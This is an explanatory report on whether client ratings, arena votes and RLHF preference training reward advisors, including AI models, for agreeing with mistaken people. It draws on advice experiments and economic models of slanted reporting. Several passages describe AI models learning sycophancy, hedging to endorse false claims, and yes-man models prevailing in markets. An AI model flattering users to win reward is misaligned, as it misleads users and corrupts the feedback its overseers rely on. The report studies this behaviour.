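# Does human feedback select against advisors who are right but disagreeable?

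## What does it mean for feedback to select against a correct but disagreeable advisor?

People who cannot settle a question alone ask a doctor, a consultant, a forecaster or, increasingly, an AI model. They then give feedback by coming back or staying away, leaving a rating, recommending the advisor to a friend, or clicking on the better of two answers. Over time, this feedback determines which advisors prosper. It may favour advisors who are right, but it may also favour advisors who tell people what they already believe.

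Suppose a government borrows £100 billion at 5% interest and pays its lenders £5 billion a year. A client asks two advisors how long the government will take to repay the debt, thinking that the answer depends on the borrowing terms. One advisor agrees. The other says the government will keep paying forever without reducing the debt, because £5 billion covers only each year's interest. The second advisor is right, but the client doesn't know that and must choose which advisor to ask next time.

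The question comes from an experiment in *The Expert and The Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020), which gave students at two English universities eleven economics problems of this sort. After answering each one, the students saw the answers of two computerised advisers. In most sessions, one adviser had an 85% chance of giving the answer that academic economists agreed on. The other always gave the answer most popular with an earlier group of laypeople, which was correct on six of the eleven questions. The students then had to pick one adviser to answer all eleven questions for them, in most sessions for money, and most picked the less accurate one.

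An advisor here is a person or an AI model whose judgement someone else consults before deciding. A client is the person who consults the advisor, and whose choices or ratings determine how the advisor fares. The claim under examination is that where clients reward agreement, accurate advisors lose clients, reputation or training reward (the score that steers how a developer trains an AI model), even though their advice is more often correct. The main empirical question is whether clients do reward agreement, and how strongly.

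The claim also concerns only agreement with a client who is wrong, since an advisor who agrees with a client who is right has done nothing wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a person's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inappropriate agreement", and calls the opposite fault, strongly challenging a valid claim, "inappropriate pushback". An advisor who loses clients through inappropriate pushback is not evidence that feedback selects against correct advisors.

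### Contradiction, bluntness and doubt

In this report, a disagreeable advisor contradicts the client when the evidence calls for it. The word describes only the content of the advice, so a disagreeable advisor can still be courteous.

Suppose a client is asked whether Roger Bannister ran the first four-minute mile before or after 1950, a history question of the kind used in some of the experiments in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024). The client answers "before". Bannister ran it in 1954, so an accurate advisor has to contradict the client. The advisor can do that bluntly, with "wrong, after", or more gently, by granting that the date is easy to misplace and then giving the same answer.

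A reply can also be blunt without contradicting the person it addresses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the person to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run followed by rest. Both give nearly the same practical advice, so preferring the warm reply shows that a person dislikes bluntness but doesn't show how they react to being corrected.

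Admitting uncertainty is a separate matter. The advisor on the Bannister question might say "after, but I would only put it at 70%". If the advisor is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred answers given with 70% confidence will be true. A client who wants reassurance may dislike such an answer even if it agrees with their own. An advisor can also use doubt to hide agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list hedging among the ways an AI model can endorse a mistaken claim without saying so outright. Honest and evasive doubt can sound much alike to the client, and the difference is whether the doubt matches the evidence.

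Real advisors often combine these traits, so it is hard to tell why a client left. If a consultant curtly tells a client that the plan is probably a mistake, and the client never calls again, the client may have disliked the contradiction, the curtness, or the word "probably". A good test varies one trait and holds the others constant. Even careful measurements can mix the traits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade replies on a scale from "strong challenge" at 0, through "soft challenge" and several neutral grades, to "explicit validation" at 6. On this scale, a rater who prefers the gentler of two corrections appears to prefer the more agreeable reply, even though both replies told the user that they were mistaken.

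### Dropping an advisor and changing one

Feedback can make advice more agreeable in two ways. In selection, clients keep some advisors and drop others, but each advisor keeps giving the same kind of advice. In adaptation, the same advisor learns what clients reward and changes what they say.

If five of ten advisors contradict clients when they should, and clients drop three of those five, only two of the remaining seven will speak up. The share of candid advisors has fallen from 50% to 29%, even though no advisor has changed their behavior. If clients instead drop nobody, but three of the five notice that their ratings suffer and stop contradicting clients, only two in ten will speak up. A survey of the advice on offer would show a decline in both cases, but it would not show which had happened.

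The difference matters because a client who has dropped a candid advisor can, in principle, go back, whereas an advisor who has adapted may no longer offer candid advice. The client may not notice the change, because the advisor is still the same person. The two computerised advisors in the economics experiment could not adapt, so the experiment tests only how clients respond to advisors. It cannot show what a human economist would have done after being passed over a few times.

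### How the feedback travels

The simplest feedback loop is repeat business. A client states a problem, usually with some opinion already formed, hears the advice, decides, and later either returns to the same advisor or tries another. The client has only their own experience to go on, including how often the advisor agreed with them. Jaquiery and Yeung reproduced this loop in the laboratory. Participants completed a block of questions with each of two advisors, and for each question they gave an initial answer, heard the advice and gave a final answer. They could then choose which of the two would advise them on each further question.

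Public reputation lets one client's feedback influence other people's choice of advisor. Clients rate the advisor, someone combines the ratings, and new clients choose based on the result. An advisor who irritates a client by correcting them can therefore lose other clients whom the advisor would have served well and who might not have minded being corrected.

For AI models, the clearest case of public reputation is the arena, a website where people compare models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large one, which began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and then votes for one, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes feed a public ranking, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and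 Zhu, 2026) notes that buyers use it to choose models. The site, now called Arena, reports more than 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month.

To turn the votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every contestant a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. If those scores are *a* and *b*, then

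P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. In practice, the statistician starts with the recorded votes and finds the scores that make them most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the best-fitting gap is 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If B also wins 60 of 100 against C, then A leads C by 0.81, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if no visitor has ever compared the two. Because the scores summarise only votes, accuracy raises a model's score only as far as voters notice it and vote for it.

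The third loop, preference training, acts on the AI model itself. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Lambert describes the usual method. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. People compare alternative answers to the same question and mark which is better. From these judgements the developers build a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number for each answer. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating answers as the contestants. For example, the penalty for a pair is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

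In the last step, the assistant writes new answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person has to read these answers. If the raters liked being agreed with and the reward model learned this preference, it can reward agreement on questions that no rater saw, and further optimisation can strengthen the effect.

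The client is not always easy to identify. An arena voter wrote the question and may hold a view on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a widely used set of judgements by paid workers, who had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A worker who only pretends to hold a mistaken belief may well take correction more calmly than someone who holds it.

Developers also no longer rely on preference training alone to shape a model after its initial training on text. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several components. A newer one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned score with a check on the answer, such as running a program to see whether it works. Where a sound check exists, a correct answer is rewarded no matter whom it contradicts. But there is no such check for much of the advice people want, such as advice about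 a business plan or a quarrel with a sister.

Preference training is almost purely adaptation. When clients keep returning to the advisors they prefer and the advisors never change, the process is pure selection. Arenas, where people vote on models' answers, combine the two. LMArena told visitors that their votes had already changed how developers train models and which models they release.

### What would count as evidence

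Feedback selects against a correct but disagreeable advisor only if agreement outweighs accuracy when the client is wrong. Showing that people like agreement is not enough to establish this. Suppose, using the same formula, that clients score an answer 1 point higher for being correct and 0.6 points higher for agreeing with them. When the client is right, the accurate answer gets both. When the client is wrong, the accurate answer gets 1 point and the agreeing answer gets 0.6, so the accurate answer wins about 60% of the time even though these clients like agreement. If agreement adds 1.4 points instead, the accurate answer wins only about 40% of the time.

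A finding that preferred answers are, on average, more agreeable tells us little about whether feedback selects against correct but disagreeable advisors, because much of that agreement may be with people who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same point about preference data, and treat agreement with invalid, unsupported or otherwise doubtful claims as a better test. Showing that preference training favors agreement over correction takes even stronger evidence. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement can win most of its comparisons with correction and still earn a lower average reward, if it loses a few of them very heavily.

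The effect of feedback also depends on how often clients are wrong. An accurate advisor and a flatterer give the same answer when the client is right, so feedback can distinguish them only when the client is wrong. Suppose an arena's voters are mistaken on one question in ten, and the flatterer wins 60% of the votes on those questions and half the votes on the rest. The flatterer then wins 51% of all votes, a lead of 0.04 points, compared with 0.41 if only the mistaken voters were counted. A strong preference for the flatterer among mistaken voters can therefore nearly disappear in an overall ranking. In the economics experiment, the popular answer was wrong on five of eleven questions, so the experiment probably reveals the difference between its two advisors faster than clients' everyday choices would.

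Finally, a preference for agreement has to persist after clients learn whether the advice was correct (outcome feedback). A client who never finds out how the government's debt turned out may drop the better advisor in good faith. If clients switch back once they learn the answers, the problem is missing information, and the claim holds only where outcomes stay hidden. If they stay with the agreeing advisor after seeing it fail, the claim is much stronger. Alysandratos and colleagues added a final stage in which participants learned the correct answer after each question and could change advisors before the next. Jaquiery and Yeung ran their history questions both with and without feedback.

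Outside the laboratory, such prompt feedback is often missing. Visitors to an arena learn which models they were comparing, but not which answer was true. In economic policy, clients may choose whom to consult long before anyone can establish who was right. Alysandratos and colleagues remark that economists may need decades to measure the effect of a minimum-wage reform in a way that most of them accept.

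## Why might a sensible client drop an advisor who is right?

A client who never learns which answer was true can still compare the advice with their own opinion. If that opinion is usually right, advisors who contradict it will, on average, be worse informed than advisors who share it. So a client who wants only the truth can reasonably think less of an advisor who disagreed, even though that advisor will sometimes have been right.

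If a newspaper reports that scientists have produced cold fusion, a reader who considers cold fusion very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information or poor judgement. Given what the reader knows, that conclusion is reasonable, even if the report is true. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) uses this example and bases a theory of slanted news on this kind of inference.

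Suppose a client is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. Good advisors are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, and the client thinks this advisor is equally likely to be either. A good advisor contradicts the client when the client is right and the advisor wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or when the client is wrong and the advisor right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), which makes 26% of the time. For a poor advisor the same sum gives 0.32 + 0.12, or 44%. After one disagreement, the chance that the advisor is good is therefore

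0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44) = 37%

Agreement would have raised the client's confidence in the advisor from 50% to 57%. The disagreement also lowers the client's confidence in their own answer from 80% to 57%, so they take the advice seriously and still think less of the advisor.

The penalty for disagreeing depends on how sure the client was. A client who was 95% sure lowers their estimate of the chance that the advisor is good to 25%, while a client with no opinion has no reason to change theirs. If the client later learns the true answer, their earlier opinion no longer matters. The estimate rises to 60% if the advisor was right and falls to 20% if the advisor was wrong.

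All this assumes that advisors say what they think. Among honest advisors, agreement is a weak but fair guide to quality, since the good ones agree with this client 74% of the time and the poor ones 56%. It becomes less reliable when advisors realise that clients are judging them by it.

### Slanting towards the client

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's basic model, a newspaper is either excellent or ordinary, and readers don't know which. The editors of an excellent paper always learn the truth and print it. The editors of an ordinary paper have evidence that is only sometimes right, and they can print what they like. They want readers to think the paper is excellent, because that brings in money later.

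If readers never find out the truth, these editors gain by printing what readers expect. They can't do it every time, though, because readers would then know that any surprising story came from an excellent paper. They strike a balance when an ordinary paper supports the readers' view exactly as often as an excellent one would. Suppose readers are 70% sure of something, and an ordinary paper's evidence is right 80% of the time. Honest editors at that paper would support the readers' view in 62% of cases. To match the excellent paper's 70%, they must misreport about a fifth of the evidence that points the other way.

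Once advisors learn to fake agreement, it no longer indicates quality. Readers who understand this stop rewarding it, so disagreeing with them no longer hurts a paper. In the full theory, mediocre advisors adapt and everyone loses information, but the theory does not by itself predict that the best advisors will disappear. That would happen only if clients kept treating agreement as a good sign after advisors had learned to fake it.

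Outcome feedback gives the editors a reason not to slant, because readers may find out that a slanted story is false. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that editors slant less as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and stop slanting once that likelihood passes some level short of certainty. In the example just given, if half of all papers are excellent, income rises in proportion to reputation, and the editors begin with no view of their own, they earn more by reporting honestly once readers learn the truth about more than one story in five.

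Competition helps in the same way, since a rival's report can expose a false story, but only if the rival is independent. When one owner controls all the papers and they share a reputation, the ordinary ones confirm each other's mistakes, and adding more makes no difference. Competition can also fail when readers hold opposite opinions. In one stable outcome, two papers each slant their news towards their own readers, and each group believes its own paper is more informative. But the same model also has stable outcomes in which every reader gets honest news.

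Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence fits the part about feedback fairly well. Weather forecasters, whose predictions anyone can check the next day, are well calibrated. The *New York Times* sports editors' picks from 1994 to 2000 showed no overall bias towards the two New York football teams, although local readers would presumably have enjoyed some. Neither case varies the feedback while holding everything else constant, so both are suggestive at best.

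Their account also makes some familiar evidence harder to interpret. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper found that people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results matched their own views. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that readers who simply doubt surprising results would give the same ratings, even if they had no desire to hear that they are right. Many researchers take the ratings as proof of that desire.

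### The boss, the suspected partisan and the mechanic

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) gives another reason why honest advice might go unrewarded, this time in a firm. A boss wants an employee to work hard on an estimate, such as how many weeks a project will take, but can check it only against their own rough guess. The boss therefore pays the employee for coming close to that guess, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model. An employee who doesn't know the guess does best by studying the project, because the guess is itself an estimate of the truth. But if the employee's research suggests 30 weeks and they find out that the boss has 20 in mind, they will earn less by answering honestly. The employee then spends some of the effort meant for the project on working out what the boss thinks.

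Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagree, and show that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. The Overcoming Bias essay objects that the boss in Prendergast's model ought to hide their opinion until the report is in, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The essay attributes this to the bosses' own superiors, who may see staff disagreeing with their manager as a sign that the manager is bad.

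Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an advisor who wants exactly what the client wants but can't prove it. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A policy maker who hears this will think it somewhat more likely that the scientist is racist, and will discount the scientist's advice on later questions. A scientist who cares about those questions has a reason to recommend affirmative action despite this conclusion.

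A sensible client can trust an advisor less even after learning that the advice was right. Suppose half of all advisors are biased and always make the same recommendation, while the other half honestly report evidence that is right three times in four. When that recommendation is correct, all the biased advisors make it, but only 75% of the honest ones do. A client who hears it and then sees that it was correct should lower their estimate of the chance that the advisor is honest from 50% to 43%. (Had it been wrong, the estimate should have fallen to 20%.) Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with today's, the client learns nothing from today's advice.

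The result depends on advisors having imperfect evidence that they can't show to clients, such as an expert's impression, and on clients suspecting a bias in one known direction. If advisors could show their evidence, or if it were perfect, concern for reputation could keep them honest. A client who resolved to ignore advisors' reputations might be worse off, because concern for reputation also restrains advisors who really are biased.

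*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a client who can walk away from an advisor. The advisor is a car mechanic, and each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Customers can see what the mechanic did to earlier cars, but not what those cars needed.

Wolitzky (2024) sets out the resulting argument in *Reputation in Markets*. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of mechanics are dishonest, and that a customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. Dishonest mechanics always replace the engine and honest ones do so half the time, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. The chance of dishonesty is 64% after four replacements in a row and 78% after five. Customers stay away once it passes two-thirds.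 If an honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row and the next car also needs a new one, replacing it would end the business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove the mechanic honest, so a mechanic who cares enough about the future does the tune-up.

Customers can foresee this, so they stay away after four replacements. A fourth replacement would therefore lose the mechanic all future customers, so an honest mechanic will avoid it, and customers will stay away after three. The same reasoning applies to the third replacement, and so on back to the first, until nobody visits a mechanic even though nine in ten are honest.

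In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) found that this can still happen when customers have imperfect information about how earlier repairs turned out. It doesn't happen if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic would do the right repair even if it hurt the business, or if the mechanic can prove their honesty harmlessly, for example with a large enough gift of money. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when customers have long-run interests too, and most real relationships between clients and advisors are closer to that than to a series of one-time dealings with strangers.

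Of these three models, only Prendergast's is about agreeing with someone. In his model, an employee copies the boss's opinion, so a boss without an opinion would have no yes-men. In Morris's model, the client has no view on the question, and an honest advisor avoids the answer a biased one would give. By that logic, an advisor suspected of flattery would gain from disagreeing. Ely and Välimäki's mechanic also tries to look honest, but customers expect the distortion and leave, so honest and dishonest mechanics both lose their business. Prendergast and Morris describe advisors who adapt, while Ely and Välimäki describe a market that closes because clients expect advisors to adapt. That also differs from a market where clients keep the flatterers and drop the rest.

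### How often must the truth come out?

That last possibility requires an accurate advisor and a flatterer to compete for the same clients. The following model is only an illustration. Its clients are simpler than the ones economists assume, and its numbers were chosen for convenience.

Clients bring yes-or-no questions on which they already have an opinion, which is right with probability *p*. An accurate advisor is right with probability *q*, which is higher than *p*, and its mistakes are independent of the client's. A yes-man always agrees with the client. After each question, the client sees the outcome with probability *v*. A client who sees it keeps the advisor if the advice was right, and a client who doesn't see it keeps the advisor if they agreed. A newcomer replaces each client who leaves, and newcomers choose between the advisors in proportion to how many clients each still has.

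When clients see the outcome, the accurate advisor has an advantage of *q* − *p*. When they don't, the yes-man keeps everyone, and the accurate advisor loses every client whom they contradicted. They contradict the client with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), so the accurate advisor gains market share only if

*v* / (1 − *v*) > [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] / (*q* − *p*)

If clients are right 70% of the time and the accurate advisor 90%, the right-hand side is 0.34 / 0.20 = 1.7. Clients must then see the outcome at least 63% of the time. Starting from equal shares, the model gives these results on either side of that threshold:

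| | Outcome seen 30% of the time | Outcome seen 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clients the accurate advisor keeps each round | 73% | 85% |
| Clients the yes-man keeps each round | 91% | 76% |
| Accurate advisor's market share after ten rounds | 10% | 76% |

Greater accuracy helps an advisor less than one might expect. Even an advisor who is never wrong needs clients to see at least half the outcomes, because each correction whose outcome goes unseen loses the advisor a client. The share they need to see rises as clients become better informed. If clients are right 85% of the time and the advisor 90%, it reaches 81%, because the advisor's small advantage rarely shows up but the two still disagree on 22% of questions.

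The harshest assumption is that clients leave after a single disagreement they can't check. The client in the earlier example, who only lowered the advisor's chance of being good to 37%, might well try the advisor again. If clients forgive three out of four such disagreements, the threshold falls from 63% to 30%. The assumption that the advisor's and client's mistakes are independent matters less. If the accurate advisor were right whenever the client was, and also right on two-thirds of the questions the client got wrong, the threshold would be 50%.

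The collapse to 10% depends on newcomers following the crowd. If they split evenly between the two advisors instead, and clients see 30% of outcomes, the accurate advisor would still lose most of the market, but its share would settle at about 25%.

The model also treats every outcome as equally likely to come to light, which makes real life look better than it is. A client who launches a bad product despite a warning will find out that the advisor was right, but one who cancels the launch may never know, and can go on believing that the product would have sold.

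Most importantly, these clients never notice that the yes-man agrees with everything, whereas the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would notice and stop counting agreement in the yes-man's favour. Experiments on how people choose advisors can test whether real people make that correction.

### When competition produces honest advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful result. It considers a user who can consult several AI models, none of which serves the user's interests well. The example is a doctor choosing between models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours treatments that work, but also favours its sponsor's drugs. These biases point in different directions and cancel out in the average if every relevant company takes part, leaving the doctor's own aim of treating the patient.

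The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals, with no negative weights and possibly a constant added, must come close to the user's goals. Formally, the user's utility function must lie approximately in the "convex hull" of the providers' utility functions. Each provider commits to a way of answering before the user arrives. The user knows how every model answers and makes the best use of that knowledge.

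Collina and colleagues then prove three results about the game's equilibria, the situations in which no provider can gain by changing its model alone:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best decision, the user does just as well with the misaligned ones.
- If such a model could teach the user the approximate value of each option, the user does nearly as well even when they sometimes choose badly. Here the user reports their beliefs truthfully, and picks better options more often than worse ones.
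- If the user tries all the models and then uses only the best of them, they again do nearly as well as with an aligned model, with no further assumptions about what the user and the models know.

To see why the last result holds, suppose every model on offer gave the user much worse results than an aligned one. Switching to aligned advice would raise the user's utility. Since that utility is roughly a weighted average of the providers' utilities, the switch would also benefit at least one provider. That provider could offer the aligned model and win the user, so the original situation wouldn't be stable.

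The condition about goals is plausible when the providers' biases differ. In tests with ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion polls, Collina and colleagues found that a weighted mix of models matched the target preferences better than any single model did. The condition fails when the providers share a bias. If every company's model favoured the same drug, no average of the models would remove that preference. A shared interest in not challenging users' existing opinions would be such a bias.

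*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, extends the result to many users. If providers can tailor a model to each user, and their goals meet a similar condition, every user can do about as well as with an aligned model. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, in some cases users learn essentially nothing useful from the models. As in the earlier result, users choose the provider that is actually best for them after a period of experiment.

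The second result's guarantee holds when clients make random mistakes in the final decision, as long as they remain more likely to choose better options. It can fail when a client systematically mistakes agreement for accuracy. Suppose the accurate advisor and the yes-man from the retention model are two AI models on trial. The accurate one is right 90% of the time but agrees with the client on only 66% of questions, while the yes-man is right 70% of the time and agrees on all of them. A client who keeps whichever model gave more answers that seemed right will choose the yes-man. A provider that switched to honest answers would then gain nothing, because it wouldn't win the client, so a market full of yes-men could be stable.

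How the client runs the trial therefore matters a great deal. A hospital that tested each model on old cases with known diagnoses would come close to the evaluation that Collina and colleagues assume. A patient who asked each model about their own symptoms would not come close, because they would keep the one that sounded right without knowing the correct diagnosis.

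## When people choose an advisor, do they choose agreement or accuracy?

The theory leaves open how many real clients would keep whichever advisor sounded right. Jaquiery and Yeung tried to find out in nine online experiments. They recruited 416 people and analysed the choices of 360. The advisors were simple computer programs, so they could set how often each one was right and how often it agreed with the participant.

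In the dots task, participants saw two boxes for three-tenths of a second and said which held more dots. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time. In the dates task, which used history questions like the one about Roger Bannister, they were right only 59% of the time. Before choosing between two advisors, participants usually had 60 trials with each in the dots task and 15 questions with each in the dates task. In some of the dates experiments, they also saw the correct answer after each of these questions.

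The researchers programmed each advisor by setting how often it agreed with participants when they were right and how often it agreed when they were wrong. In one dots experiment, the agreeing advisor agreed with 84% of participants' correct answers and 61% of their wrong ones, while the other advisor agreed with 66% and 17%, respectively. Both advisors were right about 71% of the time, but the agreeing advisor agreed with participants on 77% of trials and the other on 52%.

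Other experiments set accuracy against agreement. In the dots version, one advisor was right 80% of the time. The other agreed with 80% of the participant's answers, right or wrong, so it was right only 63% of the time. In the dates version, participants marked a span of years on a timeline. The accurate advisor's marker was about four years from the true date on average, while the agreeing advisor's was about four years from the participant's guess and almost 16 years from the true date.

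The table shows how often participants picked the advisor named first in each row.

| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

The four results between 45% and 52% are all compatible with an even split. The other five are not.

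People who got no feedback tended to prefer the advisor who agreed with them more, at least when the two advisors were about equally accurate. Jaquiery and Yeung had also predicted that, without feedback, people would choose an agreeing advisor over an accurate one, but they showed no such preference. With feedback, people preferred the accurate advisor, and this was the strongest preference in any of the nine experiments.

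The even split is an average over some people who picked the accurate advisor every time, some who picked the agreeing one every time, and others spread out in between. Someone choosing at random would pick the same advisor in all ten choices only about once in 500 attempts, so the people who never switched weren't choosing at random. But they may have settled on a favourite for reasons unrelated to the advice. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, so we can't tell from the data whether a preference for agreement is a lasting trait.

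The samples were also small. Only 29 people chose between accuracy and agreement in the dates task without feedback, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 64%. The drop from 51% to 17% is large enough to trust, but the drop from 63% to 52% in the middle row could be chance, so it is less clear that feedback weakens the preference for agreement itself.

Still, an even split without feedback is a poor result for the accurate advisor, whose advice was far more useful. On the timeline, it cut participants' average error by almost ten years, compared with about a year and a half for the agreeing advisor's advice.

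### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

The experiments built on earlier work from the same Oxford laboratory. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain how a client can learn something about an advisor without ever seeing a correct answer. Suppose a client is right with probability *a* on a question with two possible answers, an advisor is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

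P(agree) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A client who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate advisor on 63% of questions and with a 60%-accurate advisor on 54%, so the client can rank the two correctly by counting agreements.

Agreement is a weaker sign of accuracy for clients who know less. If *a* is the client's own accuracy, each extra percentage point of advisor accuracy adds 2*a* − 1 points of agreement, which is 0.42 in the dots task, 0.18 in the dates task, and zero for a client who is guessing. That probably explains why people could pick out the more accurate advisor without feedback in the dots task but not in the dates task. In the dots task, the better advisor agreed with them about five more times in 60 trials. In the dates task, the expected difference was about half a question in 15, which is too small to notice.

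Simply counting agreements also favours flatterers, like the yes-man in the trial of two AI models. A client can reduce this problem by giving agreement more weight when they feel sure of the answer. An accurate advisor will mostly agree with answers the client had good reason to be sure of, whereas a flatterer will agree with guesses too. Pescetelli and Yeung found that a model using this rule matched participants' reactions to advice somewhat better than one that only counted agreements. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some of their participants may have grown suspicious of an advisor who kept agreeing with their guesses.

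Judging advisors by agreement fails when client and advisor make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people and four advisors in the dots task. Two advisors were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%, and in each pair one agreed with the participant more often. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. One of the agreeing advisors endorsed 79% of participants' correct answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was, if anything, slight evidence of a mistake. With feedback, accuracy affected trust most, but agreement still had some effect.

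Even without feedback, people adjusted their answers somewhat more after hearing from the accurate advisors, but they didn't report trusting those advisors more.

In a further experiment, all the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time, but they agreed on different occasions. One mostly backed correct answers that the participant felt sure of. Another mostly backed correct answers that the participant doubted, which is more useful because people might otherwise abandon those answers. A third agreed equally often whether the participant was sure or doubtful. With feedback, people trusted the advisor who backed their doubtful answers more than the one who backed their confident ones. Without feedback, the order reversed, although the reversal was too small to be sure of. People did clearly trust the advisor who backed their confident answers more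 than the third advisor.

Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated a population split into two equally skilled halves, each leaning towards a different answer. Without feedback, members came to trust their own side more, especially when the evidence on each question was weak. With regular feedback, they trusted both sides equally. Using agreement as evidence of accuracy was enough to divide the members, even though they had no desire to hear that they were right.

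Agreement also loses its value when advisors tailor their advice to the client. *Confirmation bias in financial advice* (2025), an article on the investment website TEBI, describes five studies by Alexis Gordon and Maurice Schweitzer of the University of Pennsylvania. When people asked for advice on real dilemmas, they gave slightly more reasons for the option they already preferred. Advisors correctly guessed which option that was 63% of the time and recommended it 70% of the time. Such a recommendation partly reflects the client's own opinion, so it is not fully independent support for it.

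### Choosing an expert when most people are wrong

Economics questions are a harder test than dots, because many people hold the same mistaken views with great confidence. In *‘Identify the Expert’*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) ran a new version of their economics experiment with 600 people, representative of England and Wales in age and sex. This version had ten questions with two options each. The "expert" advisor was always right, while the "populist" again gave the most popular answers and was right on four. Participants knew all this, but not which advisor was which. Choosing the expert to answer for them earned £3.15, and choosing the populist earned £1.05.

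Only 32.5% of the first group chose the expert. Among those who had more answers in common with one advisor than the other, 85% chose the advisor who agreed with them more.

Not choosing the expert was often reasonable given what these people believed. On the hardest question, participants were on average more than 80% confident, but only about a fifth of this group got it right. The researchers also calculated which advisor a perfectly logical person would have chosen, given each participant's stated confidence in each answer. That person would have chosen the expert in only 28.5% of cases, slightly less often than the participants did.

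The second group could identify the expert more easily, because the researchers told them how many questions they had answered correctly. The expert was always right, so someone who got five questions right would share exactly five answers with the expert. If they shared five answers with one advisor and seven with the other, the first had to be the expert. Working this out required no knowledge of economics, yet only 42% of the group chose the expert. Excluding people who shared the same number of answers with both advisors, and so couldn't tell which was the expert, raises the figure only to 46%.

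A third group solved the same puzzle using another person's answers and score, so choosing the expert didn't mean siding against their own opinions. They did no better, with 34% choosing the expert, so wounded pride is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Many people seem to treat shared answers as a sign of expertise, even when the answers aren't their own and they have enough information to see that the sign is misleading.

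Alysandratos and colleagues conclude that on technical and counterintuitive subjects, most people should choose advisors they disagree with. By the agreement formula, this is good advice when *a* is below one half, because 2*a* − 1 is then negative and more accurate advisors agree with the client less often. The two advisors gave the same answer on the four questions the populist got right, so they differed only on the other six. Participants in the first group were right on 36% of those six, so *a* was below one half where the advisors differed.

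But a client who is merely ignorant, and right half the time, learns nothing from disagreement. Clients also seldom know that one advisor is infallible and the other repeats popular opinion. On subjects where popular opinion is usually right, seeking out disagreement would lead people to cranks. The argument's more useful point is that people who know little about a subject shouldn't trust an advisor just for agreeing with them.

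The populist won here, whereas the agreeing advisor in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments only tied. One plausible reason is that the populist shared participants' firm convictions, while the agreeing advisor in the dots task also agreed with their guesses. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback especially trust an advisor who agrees with their confident answers. The experiments differed in other ways too. The economics participants saw all the answers side by side, which made agreements easy to count, and they chose an advisor once to make every decision for them. Participants in the dots and dates tasks could change advisors each time and made the final decisions themselves.

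### Rating an advisor who confirms your view

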